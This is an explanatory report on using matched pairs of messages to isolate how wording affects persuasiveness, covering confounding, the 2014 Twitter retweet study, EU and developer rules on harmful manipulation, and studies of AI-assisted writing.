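# Matched-pair tests of wording in measuring how persuasive language models are

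## What a persuasion test measures besides wording

Matched-pair tests of wording measure how much a message's phrasing adds to its persuasiveness. A researcher compares how people respond to two messages that make the same claim, appear to come from the same speaker, and differ only in wording. Researchers have used the method on social media posts, and it is one candidate for scoring the persuasiveness of text written by large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers and regulators want such scores because a model that can change many people's minds is equally useful to fraudsters and health campaigns.

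Persuasion here means a change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour that a message causes. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) instead defines it as an intentional effort to influence another party, which includes efforts that fail. This report uses the first definition because a test has to record an outcome, and the change is the outcome of interest.

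### The parts of a message

Suppose a city's health department sends this text message to residents over 65: "Free flu shots at the library this Saturday, 9 to 1. No appointment needed." Whether a resident turns up depends on at least six things.

The *displayed source* is the person or organisation the audience believes is speaking, here the health department. The *writer* is whoever composed the words, such as a press officer or a language model, and the residents may not know which. The *claim* is what the message asserts or asks for, including its facts and reasons. Here the message says that the shots are free and available at the library on Saturday between 9 and 1 without booking, and it asks residents to come. The *wording* is the message's phrasing, order and tone. "No need to book: walk into the library between 9 and 1 this Saturday and get your flu shot free" makes the same claim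 in different wording. The *audience* is the people who receive the message. The *channel* is the medium that carries it, such as a text message, a poster or a conversation.

Adding "Flu put sixty people from this city in hospital last winter" to a message about flu shots would change what the message claims, however the sentence is phrased. Writers easily add such claims when they try to improve a text. *Claim drift* is an unintended change of this kind in a rewrite meant to alter only the wording. It can be hard to notice. For example, calling the flu shot "quick" makes a claim about how long the visit takes, even though it looks like a choice of tone.

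### Four ways to test a model

A test that compares models varies the writer on purpose. The trouble comes from whatever else varies along with the writer.

The most direct way to measure persuasion is to ask people for their opinion before and after they read a text or talk to a model. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant then had a text conversation with either an AI system or a human persuader, assigned at random, and rated the same position again. The conversations had a median length of six turns and 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between a group that talked to a persuader and the control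 group, so if the first ended at 62 and the second at 54, the effect would be 8 points. The outcome can also be an action, such as the real charity donations the researchers counted in their last experiment. Google DeepMind (2026) used a similar design to study manipulation and measured behaviour as well as attitudes. It compared a baseline group that had no AI with two AI conditions, labelled explicit and non-explicit steering.

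Random assignment makes the audiences alike on average, and everyone in the conversation study used the same channel. The displayed source is constant only if participants believe the same thing about who they are talking to. Claim and wording vary together because the researchers fixed the position each persuader had to defend, but not the facts and reasons the persuader could use. The AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans, and the researchers attribute this advantage to the quantity of information, which is at least partly a difference in claims rather than wording.

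Pairwise judgements, in which a judge picks the more persuasive of two texts, are cheaper. The judge may be a person, a language model, or a small scoring program trained on people's choices. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models, and two of those tests were pairwise. In one, each model writes a justification for an assigned argument, and a language model compares it with a reference text by an older model, GPT-4. The judge sees the pair in both orders, because some judges favour whichever text comes first. In the other, each model rewrites the same 230 human-written texts to make them more persuasive. Each original is called a *base text*.

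A matched-pair test usually shows no source, and it can keep the channel and the judge the same for both texts. The claim can change unless the instructions forbid it, and asking for a more persuasive text tends to encourage new reasons. Judging which text is more persuasive also differs from being persuaded. Someone who had a flu shot last week can say which of two flu shot notices is better, even if neither changes what that person thinks or does.

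Most automated tests use a simulated listener instead. A second language model plays the person to persuade, and the score is based on what it says or does. Seven of the nine tests in the comparison by Dementaviciute and colleagues work this way. One gives the model four rounds to bring the listener round to a subjective claim and compares the listener's stated stance before and after. Another casts the model as a con artist and counts the dollars that the listener agrees to donate. The researchers used the same listener model throughout, so the audience was constant but was not a person. When they reran two of the tests with a different listener, the rankings of the fifteen models correlated with the originals at 0.77 and 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. The rerun used only twenty items per test, so some of the difference in rankings is probably noise. As in the human conversations,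 the claims and the wording can both vary, because the model under test chooses its own arguments.

Scores also depend on whether the model does what the test asks. Dementaviciute and colleagues count a refusal as zero. When a test asked for paragraphs supporting a false statement, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the statement in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. When it did argue for the falsehood, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Such differences are one reason the rankings of the most persuasive models agree only weakly from test to test.

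The fourth approach counts *engagement*, meaning the likes, shares, clicks and similar responses that a message collects on a social platform. These counts are large, cost almost nothing to gather and come from real people. But nearly everything except the channel varies. Different accounts post different claims to different followers at different hours, and the platform's ranking software determines who else sees them. Engagement is also a poor measure of persuasion. Some people share posts to mock them, and a resident can read the flu notice and go to the library on Saturday without clicking on anything.

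### Confounding and the matched pair

Suppose a famous footballer posts "flu shots sat, library" and gets 3,000 shares, while a nurse with forty followers posts a clear, warm and well-ordered version of the same notice and gets nine. If shares were used to measure wording, the footballer would seem to be the better writer. This is *confounding*, where two possible causes, here the fame of the account and the quality of the text, vary together and the outcome alone can't separate them. More data doesn't solve the problem. If famous accounts tend to write in a particular style, a million posts will make that style look effective with great statistical confidence. Researchers can adjust for follower counts, but these measure fame only roughly and don't measure trust.

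The same mistake can occur when comparing models. If one model's texts are attributed to a hospital and another's to an anonymous account, the first model will probably look more persuasive. A model whose texts contain six facts will probably also look more persuasive than one whose texts contain two, although in this case the model itself supplied the extra facts.

The proposed remedy is the matched pair, two messages with the same displayed source and claim but different wording. The health department could send the first version of its flu notice to a random half of its list and the second version to the other half. The *within-pair difference* is the outcome of one message minus that of the other. If each half has 10,000 residents, and 600 people come from the first half and 750 from the second, the difference is 1.5 percentage points in favour of the second version.

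The subtraction works because the department's reputation and the appeal of a free shot raise both figures equally. In the simplest model, each response is a sum:

response = source + claim + wording + audience + channel + chance

The two messages have the same source, claim and channel, so the effects of those factors cancel exactly. Splitting the audience at random makes the two groups equal on average. Any remaining difference in results comes from wording and chance, and the effect of chance shrinks as the groups grow. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least 1.5 points nearly one time in five with 1,000 people in each group, but almost never with 10,000.

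The weak point is the assumption that these effects add. A joke that works for a comedian may not work for a health department. This is an *interaction*, a wording effect that changes with the source, claim, prompt or audience. Subtracting one score in a matched pair from the other does not remove it, so a result from one source need not hold for another.

Nobody splits social media audiences at random, so researchers have had to find existing pairs of messages. A 2014 study, for example, used Twitter accounts that had posted the same link twice in different words. Such a comparison can rank two wordings, but ranking two models takes further steps because each model's wording also depends on its prompt, and different models' texts may reach different readers.

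### Who uses the scores

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that Code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It defines this as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The Code lets providers choose their tests but sets standards for them. Evaluations need internal validity, meaning the result is accurate within the test, and the glossary lists "controlling for confounding variables" among the ways to show it. They also need external validity, meaning the result is a fair guide to what the model does outside the test.

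On 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, began to enforce these duties under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes harmful manipulation among the risks that providers must address. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. For companies that have signed the Code, the Commission focuses on whether they follow it.

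Developers differ in how much weight they give to testing before release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of 17 April 2026) sets a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and severe harm could reasonably result. The company uses evaluations to estimate how close a model is to the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company will release the model externally only after an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. The framework describes this threshold as exploratory and subject to substantial change. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page also lists harmful manipulation among the risks the company assesses, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on it.

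OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the capabilities tracked in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) because it judged that the risk did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to show how its practices fit the EU Code and a Californian law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does include harmful manipulation, but it describes the company's approach as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than evaluating models beforehand. That position is reasonable for influence operations, where much depends on who controls which accounts. It is weaker for wording, which a developer can examine before anyone outside the company has used the model.

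The right response to a high score depends on what produced it. Skill at phrasing is part of the model, so any user can apply it to any claim. If the score rests on facts, it matters whether those facts are true, because Dementaviciute and colleagues class openly persuading people with accurate evidence as rational persuasion, not manipulation. If the test presented the model as speaking for a hospital, much of the effect comes from the hospital's reputation, and checks on who may speak for an organization would do more good than retraining the model.

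Under the Code, a provider can skip the independent outside evaluation otherwise required for a risk if its new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the older one on short benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk. It could score lower on manipulation because it writes less persuasively, because its prompt supplied fewer facts, or because it declined half the tasks.

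## How tweets paired by author and link cancel fame and topic

*The effect of wording on message propagation* (Tan, Lee and Pang, 2014) compares tweets in which the same Twitter (now X) account shared the same link with different wording. In one pair, the American broadcaster ABC introduced a news story with "Workers, families take stand against Thanksgiving hours" and got 46 retweets, which are shares by users to their own followers. The same story got 27 retweets with the text "Staples, Medieval Times Workers Say Opening Thanksgiving Day Crosses the Line". ABC's fame and the story's topic were the same for both tweets, so neither can explain the gap of 19 retweets.

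This is a natural experiment. Nobody assigned the wordings, but the accounts' own habits produced pairs like those an experimenter would have set up. Two earlier studies also compared matched texts. *You had me at hello* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues, 2012) paired about 2,200 memorable film quotes with forgotten lines of the same length by the same character in the same film. *What's in a name?* (Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec, 2013) followed 16,736 images that Reddit users had submitted 132,307 times in all, under various titles. The Twitter pairs share both author and topic, whereas the paired film lines differed in subject and the Reddit posts of the same image could have different authors.

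### From 1.77 million pairs to 11,404

Tan and colleagues collected the past tweets of 236,000 accounts from earlier research. They found 1.77 million pairs in which one account had posted the same link twice in texts that differed by more than spacing. They matched on links because hashtags are too coarse. Two tweets tagged #Tahrir, for example, may have nothing else in common. The count excludes retweets, non-English tweets and tweets with several links. It also excludes accounts that posted one link more than five times, because they might belong to spammers. When an account had posted a link three to five times, they counted only the first two versions.

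The filters that followed removed more than 99% of these pairs. Each one deals with a different way in which a pair could mislead.

The later tweet in a pair may do worse because followers have already seen the link, or the earlier one may benefit from a head start. An account's follower count can also indirectly affect which of its tweets people read. The researchers therefore kept a pair only if the later tweet came within 12 hours of the earlier one and the account had more than 5,000 followers. They based both limits on a separate check of identical tweets.

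The researchers then discarded the more similar half of the remaining pairs, because many people repost a link to correct a typo, and such pairs reveal little about phrasing. They measured similarity with a standard score that is high when two texts contain the same words in the same proportions. Before computing it, they replaced every link, number, hashtag and user name with a placeholder so that a changed number would not count as new wording. Because of this filter, the results describe thorough rewrites, which are more likely than small edits to change what the tweet claims.

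No account could contribute more than 50 pairs, which kept the habits of a few busy authors from dominating the data.

The last filter selected pairs by their difference in retweets. The researchers subtracted the earlier tweet's retweets from the later tweet's and kept the pairs in the top 5% and bottom 5%. These were pairs in which the later tweet had at least 10 more retweets than the earlier one, or at least 15 fewer. The median retweet count in the data was 30. The researchers excluded smaller differences because a lead of one or two retweets is weak evidence that one text is better.

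That left 11,404 pairs, so about 114,000 must have reached the final step. The two tails are the same size, so the later tweet wins in half the pairs, and a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. A second round of collection under the same rules gave another 1,770 pairs from other authors, which the researchers set aside and used only once, for a final test.

The top 5% begins at +10 and the bottom 5% at −15, so large drops were more common than large gains. The earlier tweet may have kept some advantage despite the 12-hour limit, or perhaps authors posted their better wording first.

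### The check on identical tweets

The 12-hour and 5,000-follower limits came from 632,000 pairs in which one account tweeted the same link twice, with text identical except for spacing. Twitter blocked exact repeats within a short time, and some accounts added a space to get around the block. Because the wording in each pair is the same, any systematic gap in retweets must come from timing, audience size or something else the design failed to hold fixed.

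Tan and colleagues measured the gap as follows. They took all the pairs whose earlier tweet had no retweets and averaged the retweets of the later copies. They did the same for pairs whose earlier tweet had one retweet, then two, and so on up to nine. With average(n) standing for the later copies' mean when the earlier tweet got n, the deviation is

D = |average(0) − 0| + |average(1) − 1| + … + |average(9) − 9|

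A perfect design would give a D of zero. Grouping the pairs by n matters because most tweets get no retweets, and those pairs would otherwise outweigh the rest. The sum stops at nine because too few pairs had a higher n to give reliable averages. The researchers computed D for different time gaps and follower counts. D was lowest when the copies were at most 12 hours apart and the account had at least 5,000 or 10,000 followers, and they chose 5,000 because it kept more data. Outside those limits, the earlier copy tended to get more retweets.

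The retweet counts of the two copies had a correlation of 0.853 inside the chosen limits and 0.305 outside them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the later count follows the earlier one exactly along a straight line.

The contrast is encouraging, but it is easy to read too much into the 0.853. The correlation would be perfect even if the later copy always got half the retweets of the earlier one, so the averages in D are also needed. Much of the correlation also comes from differences between accounts. If one account usually gets 1,000 retweets and another gets 20, their copies will keep that order however noisy each pair is. Outside the limits, many accounts have few followers and counts near zero, so these differences are smaller and raise the correlation less. Even taken at face value, a correlation of 0.853 leaves about 27% of the variation in the later count unexplained, although the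 texts were the same.

The check supports the claim that, on average, a second posting of the same text within 12 hours does about as well as the first for accounts of this size. It doesn't show that the gap in any single pair comes from wording. Accounts that add a space so they can repeat a tweet may also differ from accounts that write a new one.

### How often people and programs picked the winner

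Tan and colleagues recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to test whether people can tell the better wording from the text alone. The participants saw pairs of tweets in random order and chose the tweet in each pair that they thought other people would be more likely to retweet. Each of the 100 sampled pairs received 39 judgements.

The average participant was right 61.3% of the time, though one got 85% of 20 pairs right and eight did worse than chance. The majority answer for each pair was right 73% of the time, and more than 90% of the time when at least four in five people agreed, which happened for fewer than a third of the pairs. This suggests that some pairs contain a difference most readers can see, while many others offer very few clues. In an earlier experiment by Petrović and colleagues, two people judged 202 pairs of tweets that shared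 neither author nor topic and scored between 73.8% and 81.2%, so knowing what a tweet is about evidently helps a good deal.

The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. It used logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence and converts the total into a probability. Its inputs were 39 hand-designed features, such as length or the number of verbs, and 7,663 single words and two-word sequences. For each pair, the program subtracted each feature's value in the earlier tweet from its value in the later one. The inputs, like the outcome, were therefore differences between the two tweets, and a feature with the same value in both contributed nothing. The classifier picked the winner in 66.5% of the 11,404 pairs, tested on pairs it had not trained on, and in 65.6% of the 1,770 reserved pairs.

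For comparison, the researchers trained another classifier on unpaired tweets, as most earlier work on popularity had done. They used the 10,000 most retweeted and the 10,000 least retweeted tweets in their collection, along with each author's follower count and the day and hour of posting. The classifier distinguished the two groups with 98.8% accuracy. When it had to pick the more retweeted of two tweets by the same author with the same link, its accuracy was 55.9% on the main set and 55.3% on the reserved set.

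Nearly everything this classifier had learned concerned the author and topic of a tweet. The words it associated most strongly with success included "bieber", "teen", "fans" and "houston". A tweet about Justin Bieber does spread further than a tweet about someone's car, but when both tweets in a pair link to the same story about Bieber, his name can't separate them. The researchers retrained the classifier without follower count, in case it had relied too heavily on a number that is identical within a pair, but its score on pairs did not improve. Because the words themselves reflect fame and topic, leaving out data about the author does not remove either influence.

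The drop of 43 points does not measure how much fame and topic matter, because the two tasks also differ in difficulty. The unpaired task compares hits with tweets that almost nobody retweeted. Two tweets from one account are much closer in retweets, so the pair task would be harder even if only wording counted. A fairer comparison uses the same test and changes only the training data. On the pair task, a classifier that used only single words and was trained on pairs beat the one trained on unpaired tweets, although both were trained on about the same number of tweets and the unpaired one also had follower counts and posting times. A program trained on uncontrolled data therefore learns the wrong things about how wording affects retweets, and its high score on its own task does not reveal the problem.

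Later researchers gave the same problem to language models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, had models write rules of thumb from up to 200 example pairs and apply them to 300 others. The best combination was right 62.7% of the time. RoBERTa, a small language model they trained on 1,000 pairs, reached 62.0%. With only 300 test pairs, either figure could be off by five or six points. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HypoBench*, included the retweet task in a benchmark, and Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RLIE*, used that version to test newer models. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the winner 63.5% of the time without examples or rules. The best method reached 66.5%. It uses a language model to propose rules and judge which tweet should win under each rule, then weights those judgments with a logistic regression.

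These scores come from different samples, so they can't be compared precisely, but they are remarkably close to the 2014 result. One explanation is that much of the outcome doesn't depend on the text. Yang and colleagues call the spread of posts on social media "highly stochastic", meaning that chance plays a large part. Unequal exposure on Twitter is probably not the main obstacle, because the same method scored only 67.0% on pairs of news headlines from experiments in which a website showed different visitors different headlines for the same article. Accuracy could still rise above two thirds, because the training sets were small and a stronger model may find patterns that these models, which date from 2025, missed.

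### Which wordings did better

Tan and colleagues also tested their 39 features one at a time to see whether the winning tweets had more of each than the losing ones. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of 39 tests will come out positive by luck, so the researchers marked which results also passed a threshold 39 times stricter.

Tweets that used "please", "retweet" or "spread" to make a request did better than their partners. Longer tweets also did better, as did tweets with more verbs, nouns, adjectives, adverbs, names and numbers. The researchers read this as a preference for informative messages, and their measures of informativeness together predicted the winner better than length alone.

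Winning tweets also sounded more familiar. Their words were closer to the ordinary language of Twitter and to the account's own earlier tweets, and their two-word sequences were closer to *New York Times* headlines. Positive words, negative words, and having both in one tweet all helped. "A" and "an" helped but "the" did not, which fits an idea from the study of film quotes that general statements are easier to reuse. Being easier to read helped slightly, but not enough to pass the strict threshold.

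Earlier studies without controls had linked hashtags to wider sharing. Within pairs matched by author and link, the effect was weak and failed the strict test, so much of the earlier correlation probably came from who used hashtags and what they tweeted about.

Authors did not always make the changes that helped. The later tweet addressed the reader as "you" more often in 57% of pairs and mentioned more users by name in 53%, but neither change helped. Including more names of people and places did help, but the later tweet did this in only 45% of pairs.

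These tests establish the direction of a difference but not its size, because with more than 11,000 pairs even a tiny advantage can pass a strict threshold. The features also tend to occur together, since a longer tweet has room for more nouns, and the people tweeting chose them freely. "Add a number" is therefore a reasonable guess from this evidence, but it isn't proven to work. Several features also change the claim as well as the wording, such as a new number, a new name or a request to retweet.

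### What the subtraction removes

The logic behind the pairs is easiest to see in logarithms. Fame multiplies shares. An account with fifty times the reach gets roughly fifty times the shares for the same text, and a good phrase adds a percentage, not a fixed number. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the simple sum for a response becomes

log(shares) = source + claim + wording + interactions + noise

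Here "source" covers everything that comes with the account, including its followers and the platform. "Noise" is chance. Suppose an account posts versions A and B of a tweet with the same link. With initials for the terms,

log(A) = S + C + W(A) + I(A) + N(A)

log(B) = S + C + W(B) + I(B) + N(B)

and subtracting the first line from the second gives

log(B) − log(A) = [W(B) − W(A)] + [I(B) − I(A)] + [N(B) − N(A)]

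The account's fame (S) and the story's interest (C) cancel, so the researcher doesn't need to measure them or find good proxies for them. Any interaction between the two also cancels. If a sports account does unusually well with sports stories, for example, both tweets get the same bonus. The difference between the tweets then contains only the wording effect, any interaction that involves the wording, and the noise from both tweets.

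Noise remains within each pair but shrinks in an average over many pairs, provided it is unrelated to the order of the wordings. This condition can fail on Twitter. Tan and colleagues point out that some authors repost a link because the earlier tweet drew little attention. If the earlier tweet did poorly through bad luck, the later one will usually do better whatever it says, and the improvement will look like an effect of the new wording.

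Suppose one account's tweets usually get 1,000 shares and another's usually get 20, with no noise. Version B's wording multiplies shares by 1.2 for both accounts, except in the last row of the table, where it puts off the small account's followers and multiplies that account's shares by 0.8.

| Account | Version A | Version B | Difference in shares | Ratio | Difference in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
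| Large | 1,000 | 1,200 | +200 | 1.2 | +0.18 |
| Small, same effect | 20 | 24 | +4 | 1.2 | +0.18 |
| Small, opposite effect | 20 | 16 | −4 | 0.8 | −0.22 |

In the first two rows the raw differences are 200 and 4. Fame has not gone away, because it still sets the scale of the answer. The differences in logs are the same, and converting 0.18 back gives the factor of 1.2 in both cases. (The logarithm of zero doesn't exist, so tweets with no shares need special treatment. The usual fix is to add one to every count, which spoils the cancellation a little for small accounts.)

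When the small account responds in the opposite way, a single number can no longer describe the effect of the wording. The average of the two log differences is −0.02, a loss of about 2% of shares for version B. The total shares are 1,216 against 1,020, a gain of 19% for version B. Both calculations are correct, but the average counts each account once, while the total counts each share once and so depends almost entirely on the large account.

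The mix of accounts matters just as much. The average log difference corresponds to a gain of about 15% if nine in ten accounts in a sample respond like the large one, and to a loss of about 17% if only one in ten does. Both samples use the same wording and perfectly matched pairs. Subtraction removes the effect of each account's fame, but not differences in how followers react to the phrase. Lakkaraju and colleagues found signs of this on Reddit, where a title did better if its vocabulary suited the community.

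Tan and colleagues recorded only which tweet in each pair won, rather than estimating the size of a wording effect in this way. The winner is the same in shares as in logs, but the choice of scale does affect which pairs passed the last filter.

### What is lost by keeping only large differences

Keeping only the extreme 5% at each end selects pairs by their outcome, a drawback the other filters don't have.

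Researchers can't estimate the average effect of a wording from the surviving pairs alone. In the earlier example of the small account, the wording raises expected shares from 20 to 24. That gain of 4 is below the cut-off of 10, so the pair survives only if chance widens the gap. If each count varies around its expected value as independent random events do (a Poisson distribution), about one such pair in five reaches the cut-off, and those pairs average roughly 16 shares against 29. A researcher who saw only the survivors would conclude that the wording adds about 80%, when it really adds 20%, because the filter removed the four pairs in five with small or negative differences.

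The filter also favours large accounts, because it uses the raw difference in shares. A wording that adds 20% to a tweet with 1,000 shares adds 200, which easily clears the cut-off. If wording effects differ between large and small accounts, as in the last row of the table, the surviving sample leans towards what works for large ones. The limit of 50 pairs per account stops any single account from dominating the sample, but large accounts as a group still can.

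Chance still decides some of the labels, although the filter was meant to prevent this. If two wordings are equally good and the account expects 30 shares for each, chance alone will carry about 14% of such pairs past one cut-off or the other. On an account that expects 1,000, a gap of 10 or 15 is trivial, and nearly 80% of equal pairs would pass. Each of these pairs then enters the data with a winner and a loser. The figures are probably too low for real tweets, because one retweet by a popular user can bring in dozens more, which makes counts far more erratic than those of independent events. The identical tweets can be used to measure the problem directly, since the share of them that differ by at least 10 or 15 retweets shows how often a pair gets a winner without any difference in wording.

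Random labels limit how accurate any judge can be. If chance had settled 40% of the labels, a perfect judge of wording would get the other 60% right and half of the random ones, for 80% in total. The human participants' 61.3% and the classifier's 66.5% could therefore reflect either mediocre judgement of clear cases or good judgement of cases that wording often didn't decide. Both scores also come from pairs with unusually large gaps. They would probably be lower on the roughly 114,000 pairs that reached the last filter, most of which had smaller gaps.

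None of this undermines the study's main finding. The filter works for testing whether wording contains any usable signal, and a score well above 50% on new authors shows that it does. To measure how much a wording adds, a researcher would keep every pair, including ties, and average the log differences.

### Five premises

A matched pair measures the persuasive effect of wording only if five conditions hold. The Twitter study meets some of them better than others, and each becomes harder to meet when language models write the text.

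*Both messages have the same displayed source.* This is almost certain on Twitter, because both tweets appear under the same account name and an account's reputation rarely changes in half a day. A language model has no followers, and the experimenter chooses the name readers see on its texts.

The shared link is only a stand-in for both tweets making the same claim. It guarantees that they lead to the same article, but each tweet can pick out different facts from it.

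Comparing the paired tweets assumes that both have the same chance of being seen. At the time of the study, Twitter showed tweets in the order they were posted, so no ranking software affected which version people saw. But a twelve-hour gap is long enough for one tweet to appear at breakfast and the other in the evening. The identical pairs suggest that such timing differences roughly balance out across many accounts, but they can determine which tweet does better in an individual pair.

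Retweets, like other engagement counts, are a weak measure of persuasion. Adding "please retweet" was among the most reliable ways to get more of them, but there is no reason to think it changed anyone's opinion of the linked article. Retweets are the right measure only for a campaign whose sole goal is reach.

A comparison of models assumes that *the effect holds for other accounts and readers*. The score has to carry over to new readers, and the readers who judged one model have to respond to wording in the same way as those who judged another. The pairs, however, come from English-language accounts with more than 5,000 followers that chose to post a link twice, and the tweets date from 2013 or earlier. A phrase that worked for those accounts may fail for a small account, as in the example of the factor that changed from 1.2 to 0.8, or with readers who have since seen it many times.

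## Holding the speaker fixed when a model does the writing

When ABC tweets the same link twice, the tweets share a displayed source and a writer, or at least a newsroom, so a difference in the authors' skill is unlikely to explain the gap in retweets. A study of tweets doesn't need to separate the writer from the source, but a test that compares language models must vary the writer while keeping the displayed source the same, because the models are the writers.

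A writer's skill affects readers only through the text, so residents who don't know who wrote a flu notice would respond the same way to the same words whether a press officer or a model wrote them. The source shown on the notice can change their response even when the wording is identical, because readers have beliefs about that source.

### Four combinations of source and writer

| Displayed source | Writer | Example | What the difference estimates |
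|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | One account posts a link twice in different words | The effect of wording, within the range of one writer |
| Same | Different | The health department sends model A's notice to half its list and model B's to the other half | The effect of changing the writer, through wording and any change in claims |
| Different | Same | The health department and a pharmacy chain send an identical notice | The effect of the source on responses to that text |
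| Different | Different | The health department sends model A's notice and the pharmacy sends model B's | The effects of source and writer combined, with no way to separate them |

The third comparison works only if the text is identical, since a writer who knows the source may write differently for it.

Suppose the department and the pharmacy each send both notices, and each of the four versions goes to 10,000 residents. Model A's notice brings in 600 people under the department's name and 500 under the pharmacy's. Model B's brings in 750 and 520. Model B wrote the better notice for both senders, but a researcher who saw only the department's version of A and the pharmacy's version of B would compare 600 with 520 and choose A. The four results also show an interaction between model and sender, because B leads by 150 people under the department's name and by only 20 under the pharmacy's.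 *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) uses this crossed design for relationship advice. People or a language model write the advice, and advice from either source can carry a "Human" or an "LLM" label.

Many tests show no source, but this doesn't hold the speaker fixed, because readers form their own idea of the source, partly from the writing. In their conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale.

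### The same people with and without AI

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on this in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They compared paragraphs people had written themselves with AI-assisted paragraphs expressing the same people's opinions.

In the main study, 1,501 British adults each considered three political propositions drawn from a pool of 100. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the participant's own paragraph. Participants could edit the model's version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time, and most changes were small.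 They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs on 29 dimensions of the text and the person behind it. They did not know who had written what, and the researchers did not mention AI. The main analysis left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, because those AI versions would probably never have reached an audience. Including them did not change the conclusions.

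With AI assistance, the same people seemed 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale and 4.5 points more extreme in their politics. Their paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer. Readers also took the writers to be better educated, with an odds ratio of 5.3. If a writer's own paragraph gives even odds that a reader will place them above a certain level of education, AI assistance raises the odds to 5.3 to 1, a probability of about 84%. The odds ratio was 4.4 for being judged to have a higher income and 4.1 for being judged a native English speaker.

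The benefit of AI assistance varied widely around these averages, depending on how confident people seemed in their own paragraphs. Those at the 10th percentile gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while those at the 90th gained 2.6.

The three models had similar effects. Averaged over the 20 dimensions with a 100-point scale, the shift was 8.8 points for Claude, 8.7 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for ChatGPT. Comparing one of these models with another would therefore cancel much of the change in perceived prestige, but not all of it, because on 18 of the 20 dimensions at least two of the models differed significantly.

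The shift was also smaller when the model had more to work from. It averaged 10.5 points when the model was given only the rating and 10.2 when it was given the bullet points. When the model was given the writer's full paragraph, the shift was 6.0 points if it was told to "improve" the paragraph and 4.8 if it was told to "rewrite" it. Rewriting is the closest of these tasks to a matched pair, but it still changed what readers thought of the writer.

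### Trust and persuasion

Two further experiments in June 2026 tested whether the AI-assisted paragraphs also changed what readers did and believed. Both used 400 pairs from the main study in which the model had worked from bullet points. Röttger and colleagues chose the 200 pairs with the largest average difference in ratings between the two paragraphs, and the 200 with the smallest.

In the trust study, 802 readers each read four paragraphs. For each paragraph, they received 20p and decided how much to give its author, whom the researchers described as another participant. The instructions said that the author would receive three times the gift and could return any amount, so readers who expected fair treatment had a reason to give more. In reality, the researchers paid every reader a fixed return. Readers gave 1.56p more on average when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The gap was 0.58p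 in the pairs with small rating differences and 2.49p in those with large ones.

In the persuasion study, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with five propositions before and after reading a paragraph for each. Four of the paragraphs were opinions from the selected pairs, and the fifth was a control text on an unrelated subject such as lighthouses. The study measured how far readers' agreement moved towards the position the paragraph took. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than the writers' own. The advantage was 2.87 points in the pairs with large rating differences and was not significant in the others.

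The researchers conclude that AI assistance increases trust and persuasion specifically by distorting how readers see the writer. The pattern fits that explanation but has at least two others. First, the researchers did not randomly assign pairs to have large or small differences. AI assistance changed ratings most where the original paragraph was weak, so the pairs with large differences probably contain many poor human paragraphs, which almost any competent rewrite would beat. Second, the ratings include how informative a paragraph seems. A model given only a few bullet points can add its own reasons, which could persuade readers whatever they think of the author.

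The choice of pairs also affects the overall figure of 1.41 points, which averages two extremes and leaves out the pairs in between. It therefore doesn't estimate the advantage of AI assistance in a typical pair. This selection is less harmful than the one in the Twitter study, which kept pairs based on the outcome itself. Röttger and colleagues selected pairs using ratings from earlier readers, so chance variation in the persuasion results could not affect which pairs they kept.

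### A fixed name does not fix prestige

Subtraction removes the effect of the source only if readers form the same impression of the source from either text. That condition was not met in the main study, where readers inferred different levels of education and income depending on how the same person's opinion was phrased.

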